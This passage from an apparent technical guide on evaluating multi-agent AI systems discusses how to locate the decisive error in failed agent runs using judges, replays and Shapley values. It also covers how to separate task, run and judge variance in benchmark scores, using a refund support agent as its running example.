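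Training on similar failures can produce much higher scores. On Who&When Pro, a larger dataset, Jin and colleagues' network found the labelled step 91.4% of the time after training on other runs from the same dataset. GPT-5.6 Luna, going step by step without such training, found it 63.6% of the time. Who&When Pro is also easier, since a random guess is right 25.7% of the time. On TraceElephant, where the network had trained on different data, its accuracy was 35.7% for CaptainAgent and 27.0% for Magentic-One. A developer with many labelled failures from one system might approach 91.4%, but collecting the labels takes a lot of expert time.

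A ranked list can be more useful than a single answer. In the CaptainAgent failures, the network's top five steps included the labelled one 78% of the time. Half of these traces have 13 steps or fewer, so five steps are a large part of a typical run, but a developer would still have less to read.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier located 47.6% of errors in the algorithm-generated traces, while the model itself located 14.3% with the best of three prompting methods. They conclude that the model's activations often contain the correct answer when its output does not. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so part of its advantage may come from learning which kinds of step the annotators tend to blame.

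### Disputed labels

A judge may disagree with a label because the label is debatable. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

These figures give the chance that a second expert would agree with a first. For every 100 marked steps, the experts made

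3 × 16.2 + 2 × 27.8 + 1 × 56.1 ≈ 160

marks. For a mark on a step that all three chose, any other expert certainly agreed. For a step that two chose, another expert picked at random agreed half the time. The average is therefore (48.6 + 27.8) / 160 ≈ 48%.

Some of this disagreement was about strategy. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept its decision to start by writing code. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so they probably disagreed more than they would have if asked to pick a single decisive error.

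In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks underrated judges by accepting only one answer. They combined three diagnoses from the same judge into a ranking and scored its agreement with the experts' ranking from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long hand-built traces, against 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on short ones, against 0.31. The judge's diagnoses therefore overlap with the experts'. But the results don't show how many of the judge's apparent errors on Who&When were reasonable alternatives, because the new test uses different data and a different measure, which gives partial credit.

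Other results suggest that disputed labels explain only part of the problem. On TraceElephant, the annotators' initial agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. Two annotators rarely choose the same step by chance, so they probably agreed on the step in about two thirds of cases, more than twice the best judge's accuracy of 30%.

Much of the error on Who&When would also remain without the unclear cases, which make up 21% of the failures. Even if Liao and colleagues' method got all of them wrong, and they were equally common in both kinds of trace, removing them would raise its accuracy only from 50% to 63% on the algorithm-generated traces and from 33% to 41% on the hand-built ones.

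Some further errors could occur because the judge and the benchmark use different rules for assigning blame. The prompt in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* tells the judge to prefer the earliest step that turned valid information into a wrong result. A judge following this prompt would blame the sub-agent in the toaster run, which is correct under Who&When's rule. TraceElephant would count the same answer as wrong if the support agent had been responsible for checking the order. A developer can avoid this mismatch by putting the intended rule in the judge's prompt.

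The clearest evidence that automated methods misidentify the decisive step comes from runs where people nearly always agree on it. Qi and colleagues had three annotators label that step in 400 failed customer-service runs from τ²-bench. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.91, but the best automated method found the step only 52.8% of the time. Most of its errors on these runs must therefore be real mistakes, not disagreements over ambiguous cases. On 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps, the annotators' kappa fell to 0.67 and the best method's accuracy to 24.4%, so longer runs are harder for both people and automated methods.

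## Testing a suspected cause by running the agent again

A developer who can restore the agent to an earlier point in the run can test whether the sub-agent's lookup caused a failed refund. The developer replaces the toaster order with the kettle order, lets the agent continue, and checks whether the customer gets $40.

A single rerun is weak evidence, because the steps after the correction can vary and change the outcome. Suppose the customer gets $40 in 8 of 10 reruns with the corrected lookup. The definition in Who&When assumes that a corrected run always succeeds or always fails, so it doesn't determine whether the lookup was decisive. If the agent also recovers in 7 of 10 reruns with the toaster order still in place, the lookup made little difference.

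Outcomes can change a great deal between reruns. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by multi-agent systems on web tasks, three times each at temperature 0. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once when repeated. Some failures also turned into successes for no good reason. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The agent never found the weather records, but in a rerun it guessed 30% from historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

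A more useful question is therefore how far a change at one step shifts the probability of failure:

effect = P(failure without the change) − P(failure with the change)

### Redrawing an action

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, estimates this effect without needing to know the correct action. For each step k, the method works as follows:

1. Restore the exact state before step k, including all the messages the model had received.
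2. Have the same model choose its action at step k again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end of the run, and grade the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the failure rate with the recorded run, which failed.

Shah reports confidence intervals for the failure rate and for the effect, and these intervals are wide when there are few reruns. If 6 of 20 reruns fail, the failure rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52%. If 30 of 100 fail, the rate is the same but the interval is 22% to 40%.

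The main difficulty is that the agent also repeats every step after k. Suppose a run has three steps, only step 2 affects the outcome, and the agent gets step 2 wrong 30% of the time. In the recorded run it got step 2 wrong. Redrawing each step gives these failure rates:

| Redrawn step | Steps the agent repeats | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 30% |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% |

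Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2, but redrawing step 1 helps only because the agent then gets another attempt at step 2. Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing step 3 has no effect, so the rule correctly selects step 2.

The same numbers can also show how much each step contributed. Let fₖ be the failure rate after redrawing step k. Redrawing step 2 keeps the original step 1, so the difference between f₂ and f₁ is the effect of keeping that original action. In general,

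contribution of step k = fₖ₊₁ − fₖ

and for the last step, the recorded failure (100%) takes the place of fₖ₊₁. Here the contributions are 0 points for step 1, 70 for step 2 and 0 for step 3. This works when the tools return the same results each time. If they don't, part of a contribution may come from a tool rather than the agent.

Redrawing can detect a mistake only if the agent sometimes avoids it. Suppose a misleading description of the search tool makes the sub-agent find the toaster every time, and the support agent never notices. The failure rate is then 100% whichever step the developer redraws, so the method finds no cause. Yet the developer would particularly want to fix this mistake, because it will affect every similar customer.

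### Dividing blame between steps

Some runs fail only when two errors occur together. Suppose the sub-agent finds the wrong order 30% of the time, and the support agent independently fails to compare the order with the complaint 30% of the time. The customer gets the wrong refund only if both errors happen, as they did in the recorded run.

Rerunning the lookup also reruns the check, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, a drop of 91 percentage points. Rerunning only the check lowers it to 30%, a drop of 70 points. These drops add up to 161 points, although the failure rate can't fall by more than 91. The latest-step rule would assign the failure only to the check, even though both errors were equally necessary for it.

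Shah also calculates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the agent keeps its recorded actions at the steps in S and redraws the others:

| Recorded errors kept | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Wrong lookup only | 30% |
| Missing check only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

A step's Shapley value is the average increase in failure from adding that step, over every order in which the steps could be added. Adding the lookup error first raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%. Adding it second raises it from 30% to 100%. Its Shapley value is therefore

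φ = ½[(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The missing check has the same value, so the two values add up to 0.91, the difference between certain failure and the 9% failure rate of a fresh run. The equal split also matches the gain from reducing either error. Lowering the rate of wrong lookups from 30% to 10% would reduce failures from 9% to 3%, and so would the same reduction in missing checks.

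In a simulation of this case, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about 0 for an irrelevant third step, with a total of 0.909. In a second simulation, one of the three steps was important, and the latest-step rule identified it.

These are the only validation tests in the paper, and both use artificial processes with known causes. They show that the calculations work, but not how well the method finds causes in real agent runs. Shapley values are also a problem in real runs, because calculating them may require the software to keep a later action after redrawing an earlier one. For example, it might keep the $60 payment after a new lookup has found the $40 kettle, a combination the agent would be unlikely to produce.

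### Correcting an action

Replacing an action with a correct one can reveal mistakes that the agent makes every time. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to create training data from failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They gave a language model, DeepSeek-R1, the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a correction that fixed the local mistake without giving away the whole solution. The system then continued from the corrected step. If the new run failed, DeepSeek-R1 moved to the next step. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to a successful run as the decisive error.

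The published procedure runs each correction only once, so chance can produce a wrong label. In the three-step example, step 1 needs no correction, but a rerun from there still succeeds 70% of the time. When it does, the procedure stops and labels step 1 as the cause. It reaches step 2, the real cause, in only 30% of cases. With two harmless steps before the mistake, the chance of reaching the real cause falls to 9%.

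Training on the data still raised Qwen3-8B's step accuracy on Who&When from 5.6% to 37.3% on the algorithm-generated traces and from 3.5% to 20.7% on the hand-built ones, when the model had no access to the correct answers. However, some of the data came from a different method, in which the software inserted a fault into a successful run and kept the example if the run then failed. The improvement therefore doesn't show how accurate the labels from corrected runs were.

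*CausalFlow* (2026) also replaces a step and reruns the later ones to find small corrections that turn a failure into a success. A rerun can succeed by chance even without the correction, so a developer needs control reruns in which the agent repeats its original action.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this control. It uses 62 failed runs from a simulated back office of an online shop, selected for failures that the agents usually repeated. Each of 13 models read every failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software restored the shop to its state before that step and let the original agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The score for a replacement is the difference between the two success rates.

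In the control, the agent was rerun from a random step with the original action, and 27.7% of these reruns succeeded. Without this control, a repair that changed nothing would seem to fix more than a quarter of the failures. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on average, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries but sent an inadequate email about them. The models proposed different corrections:

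| Correction | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund amount at step 42 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

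Correcting the refund probably made things worse, but five reruns with the correction and five without it are too few to be sure. If three of the ten reruns succeed and the correction makes no difference, all three successes will fall in the same group of five by chance one time in six. Averages over 62 runs are much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

A correction can also work at a step other than the one where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy could make the run succeed, and so could correcting the payment, so both corrections would score well.

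### Using reruns to repair failures

*MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard et al., 2026) uses reruns to train robots to recover from mistakes. A small language model controls a simulated robot through actions such as picking up an object. When the robot fails part of a task, a larger model reads the failed attempt and proposes either a different action at the step it suspects or a recovery action immediately after that step. The software restores the simulator, tries the proposal and lets the small model continue. For each situation, the software keeps the action with the highest success rate as a training example, or nothing if every action failed.

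Bernat and colleagues apply the same disturbances, such as an unstable grip, to every version they compare. Otherwise, a useless correction could seem to work because the robot had better luck in that attempt. Shah suggests a similar refinement for language-model agents but notes that matching the random draws is hard once two conversations have diverged.

Only 54.5% of the coach's 3,114 proposals passed the test. Robots trained on the checked examples recovered from 26.3% of the errors in a separate test, compared with 5.0% for robots trained on unchecked proposals. This is good evidence that reruns can filter out poor diagnoses, at least in a simulator that the software can restore exactly.

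The reruns test whether a proposal helps, but a proposal can help even if the coach hasn't found the cause. For example, if the robot chooses the right object but its grip slips, telling it to try again may save the run even though its original decision was correct.

### Three ways to choose the responsible step

Even with exact failure rates, a developer has to decide what counts as the cause. Who&When defines the cause as the earliest decisive error, TraceElephant as the point where failure becomes inevitable, and Shah as the latest step with an effect, so the three definitions can select three different steps.

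Suppose the support agent delegates the lookup correctly, but the sub-agent finds the toaster, as it does 30% of the time. The support agent then offers $60 without noticing the wrong product, as it does 60% of the time after such a lookup. Before paying, it has one last chance to notice, but it pays anyway 98% of the time. If it notices the mistake at either point, it corrects it and the customer gets $40. The failure rates after redrawing or correcting each step would be:

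| Step in the failed run | After redrawing | After correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates the lookup | 18% | 18% (already correct) |
| Finds the toaster | 18% | 0% |
| Offers $60 | 59% | 0% |
| Pays $60 | 98% | 0% |
| Replies to the customer | 100% | 100% |

The earliest decisive error is the toaster lookup. If the developer applies that definition strictly, failure becomes inevitable at the payment. The rule that selects the latest step with an effect can give different results depending on the number of reruns. With 20 reruns per step, redrawing the payment produces no successes 67% of the time, and its effect is too small to distinguish from zero, so the rule will usually select the offer. With 1,000 reruns, redrawing the payment would produce about 20 successes, and the rule would select the payment.

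The differences between successive failure rates do not depend on a cut-off. The lookup contributes 41 points, the offer 39, the payment 2, and the other steps nothing. A developer could reasonably improve the search and also add a check before the offer.

Papers sometimes mix the definitions. Xia and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one where a single correction would reverse the failure, but also describe it as the point where the run becomes "irreversibly misdirected". In the table, the first description fits the lookup and the second fits the payment.

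Many failed runs have no point where failure becomes inevitable. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) searched 596 failed τ-bench runs for the earliest database change after which the reference solution could no longer produce the correct result. Only 66 runs (11%) had such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human colleague while the task was still possible.

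For those runs, Naagarajan and Streif use the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end, as the label. Across the sets of labels they tested, a rule that always chose the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. Where replay could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. A high score for finding the responsible step may therefore reflect how the researchers assigned the labels.

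### Cost, side effects and grading errors

Testing every step takes many reruns. For a run of 50 steps, 20 reruns per step means 1,000 reruns. Because they start at different points in the run, together they use about as much compute as 500 complete runs. Shapley values take more compute because the software has to test combinations of steps, and 10 steps have 1,024 combinations. Shah samples random orders instead, but 50 orders with 10 reruns per combination would still require 5,000 reruns. The whole ReplayRCA study, including development and pilots, used 6,258 reruns and 822 million input tokens.

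A judge can reduce the number of reruns by suggesting a few suspect steps to test. *DoVer* (2025), for example, forms hypotheses about the failure from the trace and tests them with targeted changes. The number of reruns also depends on the smallest effect the developer wants to detect. A developer would need about 150 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success after redrawing the payment in the table. A few dozen would be enough to show that the lookup and the offer mattered.

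Reruns must also avoid calling the real `issue_refund` tool. Shah does not cover tools with side effects and uses simulated tools in the demonstrations. A shop could rerun its agent against a copy of the payment database, but it would also need to replace tools that send emails or contact other companies. Even tools that only read data can behave differently in a rerun. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

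Restoring the state can be difficult too. *DoVer* reports that adding the necessary checkpoints to existing agent systems took considerable engineering work. A saved state may also be incomplete. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this with a fixed program instead of a language model, in an environment whose tools failed at random. The experiment restored 24 saved states and compared each continuation with the original. Nine of the 24 continuations differed when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time.

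The saved states were missing the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Restoring that position made all 24 continuations match. Five copies of the same saved state had always matched one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored runs with the original before changing anything, and note that Shah reports no such measurement. Comparing failure rates doesn't require identical random draws, but the restored agent must fail about as often as the original would have from that point.

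Grading errors can also create false effects. Suppose a judge passes 5% of failed refund runs at random, and a developer redraws the agent's final reply 100 times after the wrong payment has gone out. The judge fails about 95 of these runs and passes about 5. Under the latest-step rule, those passes are enough to count as an effect, so the developer would wrongly blame the reply. More reruns would make this mistake more likely. Reruns that keep the original reply would reveal the problem, because the judge would also pass about 5% of those.

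Shah recommends scoring reruns with fixed rules where possible. For the refund, a check of the payment database would fail all 100 runs, so redrawing the reply would correctly show no effect.

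## Separating task, run and judge variance

A support agent passes 50 of 100 refund tasks, with one run per task and one judge call per run. A different set of tasks might have been easier. The agent might have taken other paths on the same tasks, and the judge might have reached other verdicts on the same traces. A developer who knows how much each source contributes to the score's variance can decide whether to write more tasks, repeat the runs or call the judge again.

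### The variance of an average score

The score for task i, run t and judge call j is

Yᵢₜⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢₜ + cᵢₜⱼ

where μ is the agent's average over all tasks of this kind, aᵢ is the effect of the task's difficulty, bᵢₜ is the luck of the run and cᵢₜⱼ is the luck of the judge call. The variances of a, b and c are the task variance, the run variance and the judge variance. With n tasks, T runs per task and J judge calls per run, the average score contains n values of a, nT values of b and nTJ values of c. Averaging m independent values divides their variance by m, so

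Var(score) = task variance / n + run variance / (nT) + judge variance / (nTJ)

For the refund tasks, let the task variance be 0.15, the run variance 0.08 and the judge variance 0.02. They add up to 0.25, the variance of any pass/fail score that averages 50%. The standard error is the square root of the score's variance:

√(0.15/100 + 0.08/100 + 0.02/100) = 0.05

or 5.0 percentage points. Other designs give these standard errors:

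| Tasks | Runs per task | Judge calls per run | Standard error, new tasks | Standard error, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Judging five runs per task once each reduces noise more than judging a single run five times, although both designs use 500 judge calls. Each new run gives the judge a new trace, so averaging over runs reduces both run noise and judge noise.

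The formula covers only noise, so the standard error leaves out any bias, such as the effect of an outdated refund deadline in the judge's prompt. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent.

### New tasks or the same tasks

The standard error for new tasks applies when the 100 tasks are a sample from a larger set, such as all the refund requests the shop will receive. The agent's score could differ from its success rate on the larger set because the sampled tasks happened to be easier or harder than the rest, so the formula includes the task variance.

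A developer may instead want to know whether the agent would get a similar score on the same 100 tasks tomorrow. The tasks are fixed in this case, so the first term drops out. The standard error is 3.2 points with one run per task and 1.4 points with five.

After five runs per task, the 95% interval is about ±3 points for the same tasks and ±8 points for new ones. A developer who uses the narrower interval to predict scores on customers' requests is overconfident. Even the wider interval assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of those requests. If the developer kept only tasks that an earlier agent had failed, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise, but only for unusually hard requests.

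### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises both scores, and much of this effect cancels in the difference. If both agents have the same variances and the effects of task difficulty on them have correlation ρ, then

Var(difference) = 2(1 − ρ) × task variance / n + 2 × run variance / (nT) + 2 × judge variance / (nTJ)

The first term disappears when ρ = 1, because the same tasks are then hard for both agents to the same degree. Using the same tasks for both agents doesn't reduce the variance when ρ = 0.

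Results from EVA-Bench, the benchmark for phone agents, suggest a value in between. Bogavelli and colleagues estimated how much of the variance in task completion came from difficulty that four agents shared and how much from difficulty specific to one agent. The shared part was 18.6% to 27.3% of the total variance, depending on the type of business, and the specific part was 11.5% to 14.3%. This implies a ρ of about 0.57 to 0.70.

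With ρ = 0.6 and the variances from the refund example, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points when both agents attempt the same 100 tasks once, and 7.1 points when each gets its own 100 tasks. With five runs per task, the standard errors are 4.0 and 5.8 points. A developer who uses the same tasks for both agents but calculates the error as if each had its own will miss some real improvements.

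Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for this kind of comparison. It uses only the tasks on which the agents' results differ. If agent A alone solves x tasks and agent B alone solves y, the test statistic is

χ² = (|x − y| − 1)² / (x + y)

For instance, a new version of the refund agent might solve 12 tasks that the old version failed and fail 5 that the old version solved. On 100 tasks, that is a 7-point lead, but χ² = 36/17 ≈ 2.1, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. When each agent has several runs per task, the developer can instead use a paired bootstrap, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend. The developer averages each agent's runs on each task, takes the difference between the two agents, and repeatedly draws tasks at random to see how much the average difference varies.

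### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = task variance / (task variance + within-task variance)

With one judge call per run, the within-task variance is the run variance plus the judge variance. The ICC for the refund tasks is therefore 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60, so even unlimited repeat runs would remove only 40% of the variance, lowering the standard error for new tasks from 5.0 to 3.9 points.

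Mustahsan and colleagues ran every GAIA question 64 times and measured the intraclass correlation (ICC). On level 3, the hardest set, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of questions correctly and had an ICC of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 with web search answered 44.2% correctly and had an ICC of 0.629. On the two easier levels, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.561 and 0.662, and GPT-5's was 0.774 and 0.745.

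They interpret GPT-5's higher ICC on level 3 as a sign that it was more consistent than GPT-4o, but their figures imply that its results varied more between runs. The implied within-task variance is about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o, so a single-run score on the 26 level 3 questions would have a standard deviation of about 6.0 points for GPT-5 and 4.1 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score varied less because the model failed nearly every time. GPT-5's ICC was higher because its success rate differed much more between questions.

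ICC alone is therefore a poor measure of an agent's consistency. An agent that solves every task 99% of the time has an ICC of 0 because its success rate doesn't differ between tasks, while an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has an ICC of 1.

Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC improves too, but their own results include a counterexample. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 with search answered 77.3% correctly and GPT-4o with search 63.5%, but GPT-5's ICC was lower (0.496 against 0.735). With 64 runs per question, the standard error of the 13.8-point difference from run and judge noise is only about 0.7 points. GPT-5 was clearly better on these questions, although 50 questions are too few to show how large its lead would be on others.

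Estimates of ICC can also depend on the number of runs. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the tasks' average scores as the task variance. Those averages still contain some run noise, which inflates the task variance by the within-task variance divided by the number of runs per task. GPT-4o's ICC on level 3 fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. This bias alone would give an ICC of about 0.35 with eight runs, so subtracting it would remove most of the decline. They recommend at least 32 runs for complex reasoning tasks, but a corrected estimate would probably need fewer.

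### Repeats are not new tasks

The same paper contains two formulas for the standard error, which give very different answers. The first pools all the runs:

SE = √(μ(1 − μ) / (nT))

where μ is the average score. This treats 64 attempts at one question as if they were attempts at 64 different questions. The second formula separates task variance from within-task variance, like the three-level formula above but with run and judge noise combined.

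For GPT-5 on GAIA level 3, the pooled formula gives a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. Mustahsan and colleagues report an interval of 28.1% to 60.4%, or about ±16 points, which matches the second formula. The wider interval is the right one for predicting performance on new questions, because the benchmark has only 26 questions, no matter how many times GPT-5 answers them.

The pooled formula is also wrong for a fixed set of tasks. For the 100 refund tasks with five runs each, it gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The correct figure is 4.1 points if the result is meant to apply to new tasks, and 1.4 points if it is meant to apply only to these 100.

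### Measured shares of variance

To measure all three parts, a developer needs several tasks, several runs per task and several judge calls on each trace. Bogavelli and colleagues did this for four phone agents, with 213 tasks, five conversations per task and three judge calls per conversation. The table shows the range across agents for each measure:

| Measure | Tasks | Runs | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
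| Agent follows its policy and information | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Conversation makes progress | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Replies are concise | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Agent speaks names and codes correctly | 0–21% | 69–80% | 10–28% |
| Agent transcribes names and codes correctly (two agents) | 20–26% | 68–72% | 6–8% |
| Task completed (checked by code) | 33–47% | 53–67% | – |

Differences between repeated conversations (runs) accounted for 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance on the judged measures. They were the largest source of variance for every combination of agent and measure except GPT-Realtime-1.5's adherence to its policy and information, where tasks accounted for 41.9% and runs for 40.4%.

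Bogavelli and colleagues describe the run variance as genuine variation in the agent's behavior. Some of it must come from the simulated caller, though.

These shares are relative to each measure's total variance, so a measure with a larger judge share can still have less judge noise. For the agent built on Gemma-4-31B, the judge accounted for 37.5% of the variance in conciseness scores and only 20.6% in scores for following policy and information, but conciseness scores varied much less overall. With one conversation and one judge call for each of the 213 tasks, judge noise would add a standard error of about 0.4 points to the average conciseness score and 1.2 points to the average policy and information score. Extra judge calls would therefore remove more noise from the policy and information average, even though the judge's share is smaller there.

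Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, measured noise in points instead. Their benchmark has 258 tasks in which a simulated user sends pictures and the agent acts on them, for example by adding the right products to a shopping cart. They repeated the whole benchmark three times with two agents, and separately had the same judge score one fixed set of traces from each agent three times:

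| Agent | Standard deviation, new runs | Standard deviation, same traces judged again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| KIMI 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of noise are small and that neither changed the ranking. But each new run also received a new verdict, so the first column should include judge noise. For GPT-5.4, subtracting judge noise leaves √(1.21² − 0.95²) ≈ 0.75 points of run noise. For KIMI 2.6, the estimated judge noise is larger than the total, which is possible only because estimates from three repeats are so rough. The 95% interval for a standard deviation of 1.21 from three values is about 0.6 to 7.6.

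The unchanged ranking is also weak evidence, since it involves only two agents. In one of the three judge passes, both scored 41.5%.

Changing the judge model affected scores much more than rerunning the same judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-5.4 and KIMI 2.6 both scored 41.5% in the main results. With Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge, GPT-5.4 scored 46.4% and KIMI 2.6 scored 50.4%. The judges ranked the full set of agents almost identically, but a developer choosing between these two agents would see a tie with Claude as the judge and a 4-point lead for KIMI 2.6 with Gemini.

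### Failed attempts and poor results

A single variance can also combine two problems. Some runs never produce a serious answer, and the others vary in quality. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. The researchers gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating redshift (a measure of distance) from images of galaxies. Three of the tasks required the agent to find and run a specialised model published by other scientists. The researchers ran 432 configurations of the agent five times each per task, varying the language model, instructions and time limit.

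A completed run counted as a genuine attempt if its score beat a trivial answer's by a set margin. On the galaxy task, 53.8% of completed runs failed this test, compared with 0.5% on a DNA classification task.

Variance squares each run's distance from the average, so a few failed runs can dominate it. Scores on the galaxy task can fall far below zero. If nine runs score 0.7 and a tenth scores −2.7, the standard deviation is about 1.1. A developer could take that figure to mean that the agent's work varies widely in quality, when the real problem is that one run in ten fails completely.

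Wiedmann and colleagues also calculated an ICC, but theirs is the share of variance between configurations rather than between tasks. Across the three tasks that required the specialised model, it was 39.4% for all completed runs and 46.1% for genuine attempts. On a task about folding RNA, however, counting only genuine attempts lowered it from 45.7% to 35.2%, probably because the configurations differed in how often they made a genuine attempt.

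This version of ICC shows how well a run distinguishes one configuration from another. When each configuration has T runs, the share of variance in their averages that comes from real differences is

reliability = T × ICC / (1 + (T − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.461, reliability rises from 0.46 with one run to 0.81 with five. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs are enough to tell configurations apart on average, but individual results can remain very uncertain. On the galaxy task, the typical 95% interval after five runs was about ±92% of the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialised model's, compared with about ±13% on the DNA and RNA tasks.

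In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished only some of its five runs. Wiedmann and colleagues did not score unfinished runs, so the average over completed runs can change just because different runs finish. With the small and medium models, for example, a longer time limit increased the number of completed runs but lowered their average score, possibly because it allowed weak attempts to finish. Reporting the completion rate, the share of genuine attempts and the average quality of those attempts makes such a change easier to interpret.

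### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single-run score on a fixed set of tasks. If two agents each run every task T times, each average has variance σ²/T, and their difference has a standard error of

SE = √(2σ²/T)

A test at the 5% level requires the observed difference to exceed z₁ × SE, where z₁ = 1.96. Because of noise, a true improvement of δ will sometimes produce a smaller observed difference. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer needs δ to exceed that threshold by another z₂ × SE, where z₂ = 0.84. So

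δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2σ²/T)

and solving for T gives

T = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues used a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 points, the median in their study of 60,000 runs. To detect an improvement of 2 points, T = 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4 ≈ 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs per task. Halving the improvement to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 36 runs. The calculation treats σ as known, and estimating it from the same runs adds about one run per task for each agent.

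Smaller benchmarks need more repeats because their σ is larger. For the 100 refund tasks, σ is 3.2 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement would take 40 runs per task for each agent, and detecting a 5-point improvement would take 7.

These numbers apply only to the same tasks. To detect a 2-point improvement that would also hold for new refund requests, the standard error of the difference must be about 0.7 points. With ρ = 0.6, that takes about 6,300 tasks with one run each, or about 2,400 even with unlimited runs per task.

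Estimates of σ can be too low if the repeats overlap. Bogavelli and colleagues chose three runs per task for some tests after drawing random groups of three from their five existing runs. For the combined accuracy score, the middle 95% of the group averages typically covered 3.4 points. Any two of these groups share at least one run, which narrows the range. Groups of five would all be identical, so their range would be zero. Independent sets of three runs would give a range of about 5.4 points.

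### Dividing a budget

For a fixed number of runs, B = nT, the variance for new tasks is

Var(score) = task variance / n + within-task variance / B

The second term is the same however the developer divides the runs among tasks. Using more tasks reduces the first term, so running each task once gives the smallest standard error. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the task variance is five times the within-task variance and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

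Repeating tasks becomes more useful once the developer has run every available task. Developers also need repeats to estimate run variance or to check whether the agent succeeds every time, so they may want to run some tasks at least twice.

Writing tasks also costs money. If a new task costs w and a run costs r, including one judge call, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget is

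T = √(within-task variance / task variance × w / r)

With the refund variances, a $50 task and a $1 run, T is √(0.10/0.15 × 50) ≈ 5.8, so the developer should run each task about six times before paying for a new task. If new tasks are free, for instance because the shop can reuse old requests with known outcomes, it is best to run each task once.

A similar calculation applies to judge calls. With a run variance of 0.08 and a judge variance of 0.02, a second judge call reduces the variance of each run's score from 0.10 to 0.09. The second call is a better use of money than more runs only if a run costs more than eight times as much as a judge call. That may be true for an agent that works for hours, but probably not for a refund conversation of a few messages.

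### Keeping the best of many variants

Noise causes a different problem when a developer tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score overstates its true success rate. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the highest score will be about 4.9 points above their true success rate on average.

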